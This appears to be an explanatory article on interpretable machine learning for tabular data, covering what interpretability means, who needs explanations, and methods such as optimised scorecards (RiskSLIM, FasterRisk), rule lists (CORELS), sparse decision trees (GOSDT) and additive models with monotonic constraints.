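# Interpretable machine learning models: how they are built and used, and whether they earn trust

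## What does it mean for a model to be interpretable, and who needs it?

A predictive model is interpretable if its builders, its users or the people it is used to judge can follow how it works. Hospitals, banks and courts use predictive models to help decide which patient needs attention first, who gets a loan and who goes free on bail. Since at least the early 1990s, machine learning researchers have tried to build readable models for such tasks.

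Most of these models are supervised. A learning algorithm uses past cases with known outcomes to fit a formula. The formula then predicts the outcome of a new case from its features, which are the recorded facts about it. For a loan, the features might be the applicant's income, debts and late payments. Such data are tabular, which means that each case is a row and each feature is a named column with its own meaning. Images, sound and text are different because their individual values may mean little alone, as with a single pixel, which means almost nothing.

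Developers fit the model on one set of cases, the training data, and measure its performance on another, the test data, which the algorithm has not seen. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of predictions that are right. But if one patient in a hundred dies, a model that predicts survival for everyone is 99% accurate and useless. Many developers therefore report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a model of deaths, this is the probability that a random patient who died has a higher risk score than a random patient who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Obvious cases can inflate the AUC, however. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from in vitro fertilisation in which the reported AUC was too high because the sample contained many such cases. Every test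 score also depends on the assumption that future cases will resemble the test cases. This assumption fails when a hospital buys new X-ray machines or a recession changes who applies for loans. Researchers call this distribution shift.

A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes formulas too complicated for any human to comprehend, such as deep neural networks, from formulas that their owners keep secret. Her example of a secret formula is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors, but its documentation suggests that outsiders could follow it if the company published it. A neural network with a billion parameters would still be too complicated to follow after publication.

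For contrast, Rudin prints a complete model for the same task, which an algorithm called CORELS produced from Florida data. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Anyone can apply it in their head. For example, it predicts an arrest for a 22-year-old with two prior offences because that person meets the second condition.

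The alternative is to keep the black box and use a separate method after training to explain its predictions. This post-hoc explanation might list the features that weighed most on one loan decision, or show past cases that the model treats as similar. Rudin's main objection is that the explanation can differ from what the model computes, which is true. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) surveys a third approach, reverse engineering, in which researchers look for the internal components that cause a neural network's behaviour.

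Writers use "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. In *Managing explanations*, a paper for financial regulators, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) use "interpretability" for how far a person can understand a model's inner workings and "explainability" for how far a person can be given reasons for its output. They note that the US standards agency NIST uses the two words nearly the other way round. Readers of policy documents therefore have to check whether each author means a model that people can understand directly or a separate explanation added to it.

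### Why a good test score may not be enough

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that people ask for interpretations when test-set performance does not reflect the real consequences of using a model. Accuracy and AUC can be computed for any model from just its predictions and the true outcomes, so a person who has seen the score and still asks for an interpretation must want something the score leaves out. For example, an employer who ranks job applicants by algorithm wants productive staff but also wants to act ethically and legally, and nobody knows how to express those last two goals as a number to maximise.

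Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call the same gap incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and reason with it. A clinical model built to lower cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking the pills is incomplete, because its objective omits something that matters, and error bars won't reveal the omission. They see no need for explanation when there is no such gap, as with a postal sorting machine, because the problem is well studied and practice has validated the solution.

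The argument shows that something is missing, but not that a readable model supplies it. Lipton himself suggests that richer objectives and better metrics could supply part of it. How much a readable model helps depends on the person's aim, and Lipton finds five separate aims in the literature.

Trust is the most common reason given for wanting an interpretable model, and the vaguest. If trust means confidence that the model predicts well, a good enough test result should be sufficient, and interpretability is unnecessary. Trust might instead mean feeling at ease with the model, or being willing to hand over control to it. When handing over control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many, because if it fails where a human would have succeeded, there is always a reason to keep the human. Rudin and colleagues write that an interpretable model lets people decide whether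 to trust it, and that they may decide not to. Experiments are needed to test whether people decide well.

A second aim is to learn about causes. Researchers fit a model, notice that smoking predicts lung cancer, and hypothesize that smoking causes it. The model alone can't confirm this, since some unrecorded factor may cause both.

Transferability, the third, is the hope that a model will keep working when conditions change. Lipton's example is a model, studied by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. These patients had in fact died less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive. Conditions can also change because people respond to the model. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, has cited interpretability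 as a reason for using a simple statistical formula, and borrowers can raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits, which doesn't make them more able to repay. Rudin argues that the remedy is better design rather than secrecy, because a score people can game is badly designed, and steps that improve a score ought to make the borrower more creditworthy. That is a sound standard, but it is hard to meet when the available features are only proxies for what the lender cares about.

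Informativeness, the fourth aim, concerns models that advise a person who then decides. Lipton's analogy is a doctoral student who asks her supervisor where to submit a paper. If the supervisor only names a conference, the student cannot combine that answer with what she already knows. A diagnostic model that points to similar past patients may give a doctor useful information even though its inner workings stay hidden, so this aim does not require an interpretable model.

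The last is fair and ethical decision-making. A high AUC doesn't show that a model of reoffending treats racial groups acceptably. Lipton adds that people should be able to contest a decision, a demand he thinks researchers had neglected. This requires an explanation whose claims could turn out false, and a way to change the decision if they do.

### Three kinds of transparency and a hard case

Lipton then takes apart the idea of "understanding how the model works" and finds three properties under it.

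A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. The Florida rule list easily meets this definition. A model's size can refer to the whole model or to the number of steps needed for one prediction. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a branching series of questions, may have thousands of branches while any one case passes through only ten. A person could then check a single prediction without understanding the whole tree.

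Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive meaning. For example, a branch of a decision tree might read "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The requirement that inputs make sense is easy to overlook. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) collects evidence that people want to know how a feature relates to the outcome, how it was measured and what range of values it takes. Even a familiar feature can have a misleading weight. Lipton points out that the weight on flu vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

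Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, training provably converges to a single solution. Lipton knew of no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

A small neural network can be more simulatable than a very large linear model, meaning that a person can more easily work through its calculations by hand. Lipton raises this comparison as a hard case for the common claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. Suppose that the linear model has 10,000 features. At ten seconds for each multiplication, a person would need about 28 hours to work out one prediction. A network with five inputs and a single layer of three hidden units has only 22 parameters, so the same person could work out its prediction in minutes with a calculator.

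Which model is more decomposable depends on the features. Each weight in the linear model attaches to one feature, whereas each hidden unit in the network combines all five inputs into a quantity with no everyday name. But linear models often need heavily engineered features to match a network's performance, and the weight on a feature that is itself an elaborate formula means little to anyone. Lipton found this in his own work with clinical time series, where linear models approached a neural network's performance only with such features. The linear model is clearly better on algorithmic transparency.

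The comparison is uneven because it sets a huge model of one kind against a tiny model of the other. When both use the same five plain features, the linear model is easier to follow in every respect. But the case does show that a model shouldn't be called interpretable just because of the family it belongs to. Nobody can follow a rule list with 2,000 rules, for example.

### Interpretability as a constraint

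Rudin does not look for one definition. In her view interpretability is specific to a domain, and an interpretable model is one whose form obeys constraints that make it useful to somebody or that respect what is known about the subject. Rudin and colleagues write the idea as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f, z_i) + C \cdot P(f)$$

$$\text{with } f \text{ restricted to a permitted set } S$$

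Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the family of models being considered, such as all rule lists, and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the training cases. The first term is the average error, where the loss $L$ measures the error on one case. The penalty $P$ grows as the model becomes harder to read, and $C$ sets how much error the developer will accept for a model that is easier to read. If the loss counts mistakes, the penalty counts rules and $C$ is 0.01, then an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. The set $S$ contains only models that meet certain requirements, which apply even if they reduce accuracy. For example, a bank might require that paying off a debt never lowers an applicant's score.

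The constraints that make a model interpretable depend on the data. For tables, the usual choice is sparsity, meaning few features, rules or terms. Rudin's reason is that people can hold only seven items, give or take two, in mind at once. Sparsity doesn't suit photographs, because a classifier that used only four pixels would be no easier to understand. A constraint on an image model might instead force it to compare the picture with known examples that a person can inspect. Rudin also treats interpretability as a matter of degree, ranging from models that a person can grasp whole to models with a single mild restriction on their form.

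This definition is practical, and it explains why a cardiologist and a credit officer might reasonably want different models. But it also lets a developer choose a convenient penalty, minimise it and declare the result interpretable without checking with anyone. Rudin and colleagues admit that a solution to their formula may still not be interpretable enough to use, and that finding the right definition can take several rounds with experts in the field.

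### Checking the claim with people

Doshi-Velez and Kim complained in 2017 that researchers mostly judged interpretability on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in the effort they require and the strength of the evidence they provide.

The most demanding kind of evaluation is application-grounded, in which experts do the real task. If a model is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors should use it to diagnose patients, and researchers should measure whether the doctors catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a baseline of how much an explanation from another human would have helped.

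Experts are expensive and busy, so the human-grounded level uses lay people and a simplified task. The experimenter might show participants two explanations and ask which is better. A stricter test measures simulatability by giving participants an explanation and an input and asking them to predict the model's output, correct or not. In another version, participants also see the output and must say what change to the input would alter it.

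Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal proxy, such as the number of rules or the depth of a tree, and shows that a new method scores better on it. This takes little time or money, but it is sound only if earlier experiments have shown that the proxy tracks human understanding. Proxies also fail to compare different kinds of models. For example, counting features and examples doesn't show whether a model with five features is easier to follow than one that compares each case with five typical examples.

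Doshi-Velez and Kim expected what makes a model interpretable to vary with the task. A nurse at a bedside has seconds to understand an explanation, while a scientist with a genetic data set may have days. Some people want to know why one loan application failed, and others want to know what patterns the model has learned in general.

### Four people and one model

Most of the research on who wants explanations deals with that last difference. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) lists the people involved with a medical decision tool. Physicians have to reconcile its output with their own expectations and justify their advice to patients. Patients need some confidence in that advice and may have to explain it to their families. Other staff need to know how the tool affects the treatment they give, and developers want to monitor and improve it. Earlier schemes would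 have grouped doctors and patients together as "end users" or "consumers", which hides most of the important differences between them. Suresh and colleagues instead describe people by the kind of knowledge they have (theory, practical skill, lived experience), what that knowledge is about (machine learning, the subject area, the social setting) and, separately, what they are trying to do.

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with about fifty people from some thirty organisations. It found that explanations were used mainly by engineers, to debug models before release. One data scientist whose model had 60 features wondered whether five would work as well. People affected by the decisions seldom saw an explanation. The finding describes early adopters of these tools, since the interviews date from 2019 and many of the organisations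 belonged to one industry partnership.

Clinicians have different needs, which Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) studied in *What Clinicians Want* by interviewing ten doctors in intensive care and emergency medicine at a children's hospital in Toronto. They asked the intensive care doctors to imagine an alarm that warned of a cardiac arrest they had not suspected. The doctors wanted to see which features drove the warning, so that they could weigh it against their own judgement and defend their decision to colleagues and patients. They also wanted to know what information the model lacked, and would accept a less accurate model if it was clear why it fell short. Researchers often favour explanations that show similar past patients, but these did not appeal to the doctors under time pressure. The interviews can suggest which explanations designers should try, but with only ten doctors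 and an imaginary tool, they cannot show that those explanations would improve care.

A rejected applicant needs to know what to do next. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020) reports a discussion of software that screens applications to rent a flat. Participants expected that brokers and well-informed applicants would work out how to adjust their next application, while people who were already disadvantaged would keep being rejected. One participant proposed simpler models whose explanations people could act on. Applicants who know which attributes the landlord's software used can also object to them. But a readable model doesn't always help people change the outcome. For example, a 19-year-old man can easily follow the first of the Florida rules, but he can't change his age.

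Pérez-Cruz and colleagues separate global explanations, which cover how a model behaves overall, from local explanations, which cover a single output. They assign global explanations to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones to customers. A customer might need only one sentence, such as that the bank would have approved the mortgage if the average debt had been 15% lower. A bank's auditors want to know whether the model is conceptually sound, and the financial firms that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed wanted to check whether small changes to the inputs made the output jump.

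One document is unlikely to serve all four. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) makes this point about medicine, where clinicians want the technical contributions of each feature and patients want plain language that does not frighten them. *GFGE* (2026) argues that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post-hoc explanation automatically meets the needs of the person who receives it. A readable model has the advantage that every explanation can start from the same visible calculation, but someone still has to write the explanations.

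### Interpretability among the aims of trustworthy machine learning

Interpretability is one of several properties that people want from a model besides accuracy. A robust model keeps its performance when inputs or parameters vary, a fair one does not discriminate against protected groups, and a private one does not reveal sensitive information in its data. Researchers have written formal definitions of fairness and privacy, and can test a model against them without reading it. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that interpretability helps where no adequate definition exists, because a person who can read the model can at least look for problems. These aims can also conflict. For example, some of the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues studied worried that explanations would help outsiders reconstruct private data.

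People wanted readable models before the present methods existed. Early AI systems used explicit logical rules and could print a trace of their reasoning, but Gunning and Aha note in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that summarising a system's inner workings did not give users a sufficient explanation. In the 1980s the British researcher Donald Michie judged machine learning by its predictive accuracy and by the comprehensibility of what the machine had learned. Only accuracy was easy to measure, and definitions of machine learning in the 1990s tended to leave out comprehensibility, as Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues recount in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*.

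Some researchers disagreed, including Yves Kodratoff, who argued from the needs of industry in *The Comprehensibility Manifesto*, a lecture in Vienna in July 1994. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) described TREPAN, a post-hoc algorithm that queried a trained neural network and built a decision tree that imitated its answers. Larger networks contained more rules, and beyond a certain size the extracted trees and rules were no longer readable. Deep learning's success in image recognition in 2012 made the problem much larger. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a separate history of the field, dates the boom in research to around 2015, based on published papers and Google searches.

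DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched its explainable AI programme in May 2017 with eleven teams building systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha describe three strategies: changing deep networks so that they learn more explainable features, building interpretable models, and fitting an approximate model to a black box. The intended users were people like intelligence analysts, who must decide whether a flagged item deserves a closer look. DARPA therefore wanted tests of people's satisfaction and performance, how well they understood the system, and whether they trusted it appropriately. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reports a total of about 12,700 participants, about 10,800 of whom completed the studies unsupervised.

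## How are interpretable models learned from tables of data?

Most interpretable models for tabular data belong to one of three families. A scorecard adds up a few whole-number points. A rule list or decision tree takes each case through a series of yes-or-no conditions. An additive model has a separate curve for each feature and adds up the curves' heights. Each family has its own version of a formula in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that combines average error with a penalty for models that are hard to read.

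Finding the best model in a family can be difficult. The weights in an ordinary regression can take any value, so an algorithm can adjust them a little at a time until no small change helps. A scorecard's whole-number points and a tree's branching conditions don't allow such small changes, and the number of possible models grows exponentially with the number of features. For decades people relied on expert judgement or shortcuts, and most of the practical methods for finding the best scorecard or tree are only about ten years old.

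### Scorecards

In 1928 Ernest Burgess scored American prisoners from 0 to 21 to predict whether they would succeed on parole. CHADS₂, a medical scorecard from 2001, estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. Patients get one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for a previous stroke. A table converts the total into a risk, from 1.9% at zero points to 18.2% at six. A panel of experts chose the features and the points, as Ustun and Rudin (2016) report in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*.

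Here is an invented scorecard for the risk that a borrower will default on a loan:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more late payments | 2 |
| Uses over 60% of available credit | 1 |
| Credit history under two years | 1 |

| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50% | 73.1% |

The second table comes from the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability:

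$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,3 - \text{points}}}$$

Suppose an applicant has made two late payments, uses 58% of her credit and has an 18-month credit history. She can work out without a computer that she gets 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 points, so her risk is 50%. She can also work out that, if nothing else changes, her risk will fall to 26.9% in six months, when her history reaches two years.

To learn such a scorecard from data, an algorithm has to choose the conditions, the points and the constant (the 3 in the formula). Ustun and Rudin's method, RiskSLIM, solves this problem:

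$$\min_{\lambda}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i s_i}\right) + C_0 \cdot \|\lambda\|_0$$

$$\text{with each } \lambda_j \text{ a whole number from } -5 \text{ to } 5$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the number of points for condition $j$, and $s_i$ is the total points for case $i$ plus a constant (−3 in the loan example). The label $y_i$ is +1 if the outcome happened and −1 if it didn't. The term $\|\lambda\|_0$ counts the conditions with nonzero points, and $C_0$ sets how much fit the developer will give up to remove one condition.

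The first term is the logistic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. If a borrower defaults, the loss is 0.31 if the scorecard predicted a risk of 73.1%, 0.69 if it predicted 50% and 3.05 if it predicted 4.7%. Minimising this loss tends to produce calibrated risks, so about 27% of the borrowers with a predicted risk of 27% do default. Counting right and wrong answers wouldn't achieve this, because predictions of 51% and 99% would count the same.

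Developers can add other requirements to the problem. For example, they can allow at most three age thresholds, or require any model that uses the patient's sex to include high blood pressure or obesity as well.

### Why rounding does worse

The usual shortcut is to fit an ordinary logistic regression and round its weights to whole numbers. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the largest weights are 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding turns them into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first feature now counts the same as the second, and the last three are dropped, although together they may have carried a lot of information. Simple rounding also treats each weight separately, so it can't round one up to compensate for rounding another down.

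The weights are often poor even before rounding. To get a model with few features, developers commonly add a penalty on the total size of the weights (the lasso, or $\ell_1$ penalty), which pushes many of them to zero but also shrinks the rest. Getting down to only five features takes a very strong penalty, which makes the remaining weights much too small.

Some developers multiply all the weights by the same number before rounding, so that the largest becomes 5. In the example this gives 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, which preserves the proportions well. But the totals are about 3.45 times too large, so a score that should mean a 73% risk means 97% unless the conversion table divides by the same number.

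Ustun and Rudin tested these shortcuts on six public data sets. One task was to predict which people in US census data earned over $50,000, using at most five features. The predicted risks were off by an average of 10.5 percentage points with plain rounding, 19.5 with rescaled rounding, and 25.4 with a third shortcut that turns every weight into +1 or −1. RiskSLIM was off by 2.6 points and also had the best AUC, 0.854 against 0.787 to 0.814 for the shortcuts. On a smaller set of breast lesions, however, rescaled rounding ranked cases about as well as RiskSLIM, with an AUC of 0.846 against 0.843, and RiskSLIM's advantage was almost entirely in calibration, or how closely the predicted risks matched the actual ones.

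More careful shortcuts came close to RiskSLIM. One fitted 1,100 regressions, rounded their coefficients, adjusted the resulting points one at a time and kept the best result. On the census data it matched RiskSLIM's AUC, and its predicted risks were off by 3.1 percentage points.

### Finding the best scorecard, or a good one quickly

RiskSLIM can also prove that no better scorecard exists within the limits the developer has set. Plotted against the points, the logistic loss has the shape of a bowl, and computing it means going through every training case. To save time, the algorithm works with a cheap approximation made of flat planes. In its basic form it repeats three steps:

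1. Find the scorecard that minimises the approximation plus the penalty.
2. Compute the true loss for that scorecard, and its slope.
3. Add a plane that touches the bowl at that point.

A plane that touches a bowl never rises above it, so the minimum of the approximation is at most the true minimum. The value of the best scorecard found so far is at least the true minimum. When the two values are equal, the algorithm has proved that this scorecard is optimal.

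The basic form can stall because the first step gets harder with every plane. On an artificial data set with 50,000 cases and 20 features, it stalled in the 86th round. Ustun and Rudin's final version avoids this by letting the points take fractional values at first. It then splits the possible values into smaller and smaller regions, drops regions that can't contain the best scorecard, and adds a plane whenever it finds a whole-number solution. On the same data, it came within 10% of the best value in nine minutes and found the best scorecard in just under four hours.

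The proof helps the developer work out why a scorecard performs badly. If it is the best possible five-line scorecard, the developer knows that the limits are too strict, whereas a rounded scorecard could perform badly because of either the limits or the rounding. The proof covers only the training data, so the developer still needs to test the scorecard on new cases.

FasterRisk gives up the proof to run faster. It builds models with fractional weights by adding one feature at a time, keeping the ten best models at each size. It then swaps single features in the best model for others and keeps the resulting models whose loss isn't too much higher. Finally, it multiplies each model's weights by up to 20 different numbers and rounds the weights one by one, each time choosing the rounding that does the least harm given the earlier ones. The conversion table divides the total by the multiplier,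 so users still see only whole numbers. The search can miss the best combination of features because it builds larger models only from good smaller ones.

Liu and colleagues compared RiskSLIM and FasterRisk on loan data that FICO released for a competition in 2018. RiskSLIM failed to finish within 15 minutes for any scorecard with more than one feature, whereas FasterRisk generally takes minutes. FasterRisk also returns many scorecards instead of one. For patients having a biopsy of a breast lesion, it produced two five-line scorecards with test AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859. Four of the lines are identical. The fifth subtracts two points for an oval shape in one scorecard and adds one point for an age of 45 or over in the other. A doctor can pick whichever makes more medical sense, but shouldn't conclude that an oval shape is irrelevant because one scorecard leaves it out.

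### Rule lists and decision trees

A scorecard adds the same points for a condition whatever else is true, so unlike rules and trees, it can't easily express that high blood pressure matters only in patients over 70. In a rule list, the first rule that matches a case decides the prediction, which makes the list a decision tree with a single long branch. Any tree can also be rewritten as a rule list, with one rule for each path through the tree.

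The standard way to build a tree is CART, an algorithm from 1984. It tries every available question on the training cases and keeps the one that best separates the outcomes. It then does the same within each branch and finally prunes branches that add little. The method is greedy because it picks the best question at each step and never goes back to change an earlier one.

Greedy splitting can miss questions that help only in combination. Suppose that borrowers default when exactly one of two conditions holds, and that each condition holds for half of the borrowers, independently of the other. Asking about both conditions would predict every case correctly, but asking about either one alone leaves a default rate of 50% in both branches, so a greedy algorithm measures no gain from either question.

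*Interpretable Machine Learning* compares two decision tree algorithms on Monk 2, a small artificial data set. CART built a tree with 16 leaves (the end points where a tree makes its predictions) and a test accuracy of 69.4%. GOSDT, a newer algorithm, found a tree with nine leaves and a test accuracy of 73.2%. The gap may be smaller on ordinary data, because Monk 2 is a puzzle based on combinations of features. But a user who has only the CART tree can't tell how large the gap is.

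CORELS, the algorithm behind the three-rule list from Florida, searches over whole rule lists instead. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, define its objective as

$$R = \text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda K$$

where $K$ is the number of rules and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one, 0.01 in the examples below. The algorithm starts from a stock of candidate rules, and the number of possible lists is huge. With 100 candidates there are about nine billion ordered lists of exactly five rules.

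CORELS avoids building most of them by using a lower bound. It starts with short lists and extends them one rule at a time. For any set of opening rules, it computes

$$b = \text{share of cases that the opening rules misclassify} + \lambda K$$

Adding rules at the end can't correct these mistakes, because the first matching rule has already decided those cases. Every list that starts with the same rules therefore has an objective of at least $b$.

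Suppose there are 1,000 training cases, and the best list so far has three rules and makes 120 mistakes. Its objective is 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15. The algorithm then tries an opening of two other rules, which misclassify 135 of the cases they match. The bound is 0.135 + 0.02 = 0.155, which is worse than 0.15, so the algorithm discards the opening and every list that begins with it. With 100 candidate rules and at most five in a list, this comparison eliminates 922,180 longer lists.

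If the opening had made only 125 mistakes, its bound would be 0.145 and the two-rule list might still be the best. But a third rule would raise the bound to 0.155, so the algorithm can check the two-rule list and skip all longer lists that begin with it.

Other bounds remove more candidates:

- A rule that decides fewer than 1% of the cases can't be in the best list. Deleting it would save 0.01 in penalty and add less than 0.01 in mistakes.
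- If two openings contain the same rules in a different order, they match the same cases overall, and the algorithm needs to keep only the more accurate order. Angelino and colleagues could not solve most problems of a reasonable size without this bound.
- When cases have identical features but different outcomes, every list must get some of them wrong, which raises the lower bound.

On data with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, CORELS usually found the best list in seconds and proved it was the best within about ten minutes. Which list is best depends on the candidate rules and on $\lambda$, so a developer who changes either may get a different list. The objective also counts all mistakes equally, although wrongly detaining someone and wrongly releasing someone cause very different harms.

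*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) extended this approach to trees with an algorithm called GOSDT. It minimizes the error plus a penalty for each leaf, and the developer can choose a measure of error that gives missed cases more weight. There are far more trees than lists of the same depth, so GOSDT needs more ways to shorten the search. It breaks the problem into smaller ones, each finding the best subtree for a particular group of cases. Different paths can lead to the same group. For example, asking about late payments and then income leaves the same people as asking in the opposite order. GOSDT identifies each smaller problem by the cases in it, so it solves the problem once and reuses the answer. It also drops an unfinished tree if the tree couldn't beat the best one so far even if its remaining parts made no errors.

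Continuous features such as income are the main difficulty, because every possible threshold is a separate question. A column with 1,000 different incomes has 999 possible thresholds. Some earlier methods skipped thresholds between neighbouring cases with the same outcome. Lin and colleagues built a two-feature data set where this shortcut lowered the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. GOSDT keeps every threshold, but it can run out of time or memory on larger data sets.

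One way around this is to use a black box to guide the search. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) trains a model made of many small trees and uses it to guess which parts of the search GOSDT can skip. On the COMPAS and FICO data, this version reached a given accuracy faster than a commercial program for optimal trees, with similar test results. A wrong guess could exclude the best tree, so the proof that a tree is optimal depends on the guesses. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, report finding a seven-leaf tree for the FICO data in 8.1 seconds.

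*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. The methods that directly optimise for a small model took significantly longer to train. The extra time hardly matters for a model that a hospital will use for years, but it matters more while experts are still revising their requirements, because each revision may mean training the model again.

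### Additive models

Scorecards and trees both cut continuous features at thresholds, which can produce sudden jumps. If the applicant in the loan example used 62% of her credit instead of 58%, she would get a fourth point and her risk would rise from 50% to 73.1%. No lender believes that four percentage points of credit use make so much difference. An additive model can replace the steps with curves:

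$$g(E[y]) = b + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

For a yes-or-no outcome, $E[y]$ is the risk, $p$. The function $g$ converts it into log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, a scale on which effects can be added. The constant $b$ is the starting point, each $f_i$ is the curve for one feature, and the last sum contains a few terms for pairs of features. A scorecard is the special case with no pair terms, where every curve is a step with a whole-number height.

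For the same applicant, an additive model might display the following figures, which are also invented:

| Feature | Her value | Scorecard | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | −3 | −3.0 |
| Late payments | 2 | +2 | +1.8 |
| Share of credit used | 58% | 0 | +0.7 |
| Length of history | 18 months | +1 | +0.6 |
| Total | | 0 | +0.1 |
| Risk | | 50% | 52.5% |

The model would also show the three curves with her position marked on each. She could see that her credit use already adds to her risk, which the scorecard doesn't show. If the curve rose from 0.70 to 0.75 between 58% and 62% credit use, her risk would rise by only about one percentage point over that range. But she would need a computer or a set of charts to work out her risk.

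An additive model needs a pair term when the effect of one feature depends on another, as when late payments matter more for people with a short credit history. A heat map with one feature on each axis can show the term. Most additive models have no more than a few pair terms and no terms that combine three or more features, so trees are better suited to complicated combinations.

The traditional way to fit the curves is backfitting, in which an algorithm repeatedly fits one curve to the errors left by the others. The Explainable Boosting Machine, a widely used additive model, works in a similar way but in thousands of very small steps:

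1. All the curves start flat, so every borrower gets the average risk. If 20 out of 100 borrowers defaulted, the model's error is 0.8 for each defaulter (1 − 0.2) and −0.2 for everyone else.
2. The algorithm takes one feature, such as late payments, and fits a small tree to the errors using only that feature. The tree might show that borrowers with two or more late payments default more often than the model predicts.
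3. It adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the late-payment curve and recalculates the errors.
4. It does the same for the next feature. After the last one it returns to the first, and it continues for many rounds.
5. It adds together all the small trees for each feature to get the final curve. It then looks for pairs of features that explain some of the remaining errors, and fits a few pair terms in the same way.

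The steps are small so that the order of the features makes little difference. With large steps, training would assign the first feature effects that partly belong to later ones.

Because the curves are made of trees, they can contain sharp jumps. *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes an additive model in which the risk of death jumped at around retirement age, a pattern that a method designed to draw smooth curves could have missed. But a jump can also arise by chance where there are few cases, so readers should check how much data supports it.

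An additive model with too many curves is hard to understand as a whole, even if each curve is clear. Boosting doesn't limit the number of curves, but other methods do. For the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues describe a model that uses only 11 of the 23 features and took about three seconds to fit.

### Monotonic constraints

Sometimes experts know whether a curve should rise or fall. For example, an extra late payment shouldn't make a borrower look safer, other things being equal. But few borrowers have exactly four late payments, and if those few happened to repay, the predicted risk on an unconstrained curve could dip at four.

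A monotonic constraint rules this out. One way to impose it is to build the curve from steps:

$$f_i(x_i) = \sum_k c_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[x_i > \theta_k]$$

Each term adds $c_k$ once the feature passes the threshold $\theta_k$. If every $c_k$ must be zero or more, the curve can never fall.

Rudin and colleagues suggest computing the Rashomon set, which is all the models of a given type that are nearly as good as the best one. An expert can then look through the set for a model whose curves or rules make sense, without running a new search for each requirement.

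A constraint changes the model but not the data. If a curve slopes the wrong way because the records are misleading, as in the pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a lower risk, forcing it to slope the other way corrects the curve but also hides evidence of the problem in the records. Developers should therefore look at the unconstrained curve first.

### Why a curve can mislead

Correlated features are a more general problem, because the data may not show which of them deserves the credit. Suppose that a lender records both the share of credit a borrower uses and the number of cards that have reached their limit. In the extreme case, the two features always have the same value $x$ once they are on the same scale. For any curve $h$,

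$$\big(f_1(x) + h(x)\big) + \big(f_2(x) - h(x)\big) = f_1(x) + f_2(x)$$

The algorithm could add $h$ to the first curve and subtract it from the second without changing any prediction. Cards at their limit might greatly increase the predicted risk in one version of the model and reduce it in another.

Real features are rarely perfectly correlated, so the data give some guidance, but a slightly different sample can produce quite different curves. The curves also depend on the algorithm. The Explainable Boosting Machine cycles through the features and tends to divide a shared effect among correlated ones, which makes each look less important than it would alone. A method that keeps only a few features may assign the whole effect to one correlated feature and drop the others.

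Rudin and colleagues measured how much models of the FICO data relied on each feature by scrambling that feature's values and recording how much the loss increased. Scrambling the share of revolving credit in use (mostly credit-card debt) raised the loss of a logistic regression by 23%, but did not change the loss of a more elaborate additive model that was about equally accurate.

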